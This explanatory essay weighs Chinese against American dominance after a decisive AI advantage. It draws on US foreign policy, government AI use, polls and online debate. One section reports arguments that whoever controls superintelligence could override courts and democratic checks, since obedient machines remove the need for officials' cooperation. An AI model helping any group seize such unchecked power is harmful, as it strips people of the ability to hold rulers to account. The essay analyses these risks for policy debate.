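Owen Cotton-Barratt's comment is the most damaging to OscarD's case for pluralism. He argues that if one group holds all the power, the future depends much more on its leaders' values, and especially on how they make up their minds, than on the liberal society around them. OscarD's case therefore works only if American dominance would leave power widely shared, but a decisive advantage might concentrate it.

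### America's record abroad

People who think the difference would be small usually begin with American foreign policy. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. The targets included elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion of 2003.

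The events of 2026 have strengthened this argument. In January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. The same month, Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a territory of Denmark, an American ally. At the end of February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. China has done nothing comparable far from its borders, so someone in Latin America or the Middle East judging by past conduct would have more reason to fear Washington than Beijing.

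That judgment is somewhat unfair to the United States, because the two countries have had such different opportunities. China could not have sent an army to Iraq in 2003. A more useful comparison is how each country has treated places it fully controlled.

After 1945 the United States could have done almost anything in Japan and its zone of Germany. It rewrote Japan's constitution and banned some politicians from office, but held free elections. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 and West Germany in 1955. American allies could later tell American troops to leave, as France did in 1966 and the Philippines in 1991. The Party gave Hong Kong much less freedom to disagree.

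But the United States wanted strong, willing allies against the Soviet Union, and a government with a decisive advantage would not need them. The United States had no such rival in the Philippines after 1898. It fought a long war there against Filipinos who wanted independence, and it kept the islands until 1946. A dominant America might treat other countries as it treated its Cold War allies or as it treated the Philippines.

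### How the American government uses AI

The American government already uses AI for war and surveillance, though its surveillance is nowhere near the scale of Xinjiang's. In 2025 the State Department reportedly used AI to search for foreign students whose posts appeared to support Hamas, so it could cancel their visas. Immigration officers got an app that identifies people from a photo of their face. That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Wall Street Journal, American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation against Maduro and again in the war with Iran.

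In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. A federal judge in California suspended the measure in March, but an appeals court in Washington left a related order in force.

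Both sides can cite this episode as evidence. An American government wanted fewer limits on military AI and was willing to punish a company for insisting on them, but the company could refuse in public, sue, and win at least part of its case. No Chinese AI company is known to have tried anything similar.

In a LessWrong essay from June 2026, a citizen of an American ally draws on the American record to conclude that a Chinese victory in the AI race "wouldn't be much worse", though the writer thinks China will lose. Besides the wars, the writer cites American wealth. The United States has had the world's largest economy for decades and shares its riches unequally, so the writer sees little reason to expect it to share the far greater riches that AI might produce.

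Chu similarly argues that the Party might distribute those riches more evenly because it is at least nominally communist. OscarD fears that a state would stop looking after people once their work had no value, unless they could vote. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity", but China's welfare benefits are much less generous than those of most rich democracies, and its inequality is high.

The LessWrong writer also thinks, partly because of Shih's account, that the Party might be quicker than Washington to stop a dangerous AI. The writer cites two signs that Beijing will accept slower progress: court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, and China's refusal of advanced Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to sell. The chips are a poor example because Beijing wants to protect its own chip industry, which would help it build more AI later.

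The essay also describes American uses of AI at length but includes little about the Party's. The writer explained in the comments that an earlier draft had covered the Uyghurs, and that extrapolating both governments' conduct had become unwieldy. Without the Chinese half of the comparison, the essay makes a good case against trusting the United States but a weak one for thinking the two countries nearly equal.

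Both sides may also assume too readily that the winner's values would spread. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, fears a world that runs on cheap Chinese AI built for an authoritarian state. But he admits that American AI may harm democracy more than it helps, through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation, and that American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance industry. He also doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate.

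### Whether democratic checks would survive

The LessWrong user sanyer, replying to Tomás B., argued that superintelligence would destroy a democracy from within, because whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country as well as over foreigners. A president can ignore a court only if officials and soldiers go along with him, and machines that obeyed him would remove the need for their cooperation in the United States just as they would in China.

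Mateusz Bagiński, playing devil's advocate, suggested that an AI loyal to the whole population might represent people's wishes better than elections do. Sanyer thought the AI's builders would be much more likely to make it loyal to themselves. That seems right, since they wouldn't have to share control unless someone else could force them to.

In America, other people might still be able to force leaders to accept limits on their power while the technology was being built. Congress could require several officials to approve the most important orders, courts could enforce that rule, and employees could tell the press about secret instructions. These measures would have to be in place before anyone gained complete control. In China, probably only rivals within the Party could demand them.

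A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that American checks survive a decisive advantage. Then:

expected value of American dominance = *p* × (value if the checks survive) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an American dictatorship)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future with working checks is worth 100 and a future under any dictatorship, Chinese or American, is worth 30:

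- If *p* is 0.6, American dominance is worth 72, compared with 30 for the Party.
- If *p* is 0.1, it is worth 37.
- If *p* is 0.1 and an American dictatorship is worth only 20, it is worth 28, slightly less than the Party's 30.

The argument that checks would fail therefore weakens the case for preferring American dominance, but it cannot reverse that case unless an American dictatorship would be worse than the Party's. When Kevin Xia asked whether the United States would stay democratic, OscarD replied similarly that having a democracy that might be lost is better than not having one.

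An American dictator might be worse than the Party. Elias Au-Yeung suggested that possible American futures vary more than Chinese ones, so the worst outcomes may be more likely in America. The Party has ruled for decades and its habits are fairly well known, whereas nobody knows which president or company head might take over America, or what they would want. The same uncertainty means that an American ruler could also be better. And a Chinese leader with total control might depart from the Party's habits as far as Mao did.

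### What people in other countries think

Public opinion in the countries that China or the United States might dominate has recently moved towards China. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people between February and May 2026. China was more popular than the United States in 25 of the 36 countries and territories, and less popular in six. In the 20 countries that Pew has polled every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while China's rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

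Two other polls also put China ahead of the United States. In 2025 Gallup asked people in more than 130 countries whether they approved of Chinese and American leadership, and median approval was 36 per cent for China and 31 per cent for the United States (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*). The Democracy Perception Index, which scores countries from −100 to +100, gave China +7 and the United States −16 in the spring of 2026 (Calero 2026). The American score had been +22 two years earlier.

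Few people seem eager to be led by either power. In 45 per cent of the countries Ray and colleagues covered, more people disapproved than approved of each power. Countries are often wary of the nearer one. In Pew's survey, Japan preferred the United States by 50 per cent to 11, and India, South Korea and the Philippines also preferred it, while Canada and Mexico preferred China. But Malaysia and Indonesia strongly preferred China despite being close to it.

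Opinion also depends on the question. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 per cent told Pew that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, and 45 per cent said so of China. Yet across all 36 countries, a median of 39 per cent thought the American government respects its own people's freedoms, compared with 26 per cent for China's. Many people apparently think the United States interferes more abroad than China does but allows its own people more freedom, which is roughly what the two countries' records suggest.

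People trusted the United States more than China to regulate AI, at least in early 2025. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the European Union. Pew finished those interviews in April 2025, before much of the fall in America's reputation. In a later survey, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web.

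Polls like these are poor predictors of what either country would do with irresistible power. Susannah Patton of the Lowy Institute, quoted in The New York Times' *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds*, attributes America's decline in the polls to the Trump administration's use of force and economic coercion. We can learn little about a dominance that might last for centuries from opinion that changes so much with one president. But the polls do undermine the claim that the rest of the world would naturally welcome American leadership.

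### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether American checks on power would survive, whether a secure Party would relax, and which government would be more careful with dangerous AI. Better evidence could in principle narrow these disputes, but people might still prefer different futures because they care about different things.

People comparing the two differ in how much weight they give to foreigners. An American who cares mainly about other Americans has an easy choice, because he would rather live under a government he can vote out than a foreign one he can't. Someone who counts everybody equally has to give more weight to 1.4 billion Chinese people, who have the most to gain if American dominance brought them freedom and a great deal to lose if that dominance came through war. He also has to consider the billions of people elsewhere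 who can't vote in American elections.

How much worse Party rule seems also depends on how much one values liberty for its own sake. Beneath OscarD's essay, a commenter called Arepo cited the World Happiness Report, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. China scored 5.9, in the middle of the world ranking, and Taiwan scored 6.7. China is poorer than Taiwan, which may explain much of the gap. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might therefore expect Party rule to be moderately worse, while someone who thinks it wrong to deny even contented people a free press or a vote would find it much worse.

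People disagree even more about how much weight to give the far future. If the next few decades matter most, the comparison is about wars, prisons and living standards, and America's record abroad counts heavily against it. But if trillions of future lives matter as much as present ones, even a small difference in how likely moral progress is under Chinese or American dominance could outweigh all of that. This reasoning requires predicting how institutions will develop over thousands of years, and there is very little evidence for such predictions.

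Someone who is sure that Party dominance would be worse need not support a race to prevent it. Arepo argues that the Chinese government could be worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, and that raising international tensions could still do more harm. Comparing only Party and American dominance also leaves out futures in which neither country dominates, which many people would prefer to either.
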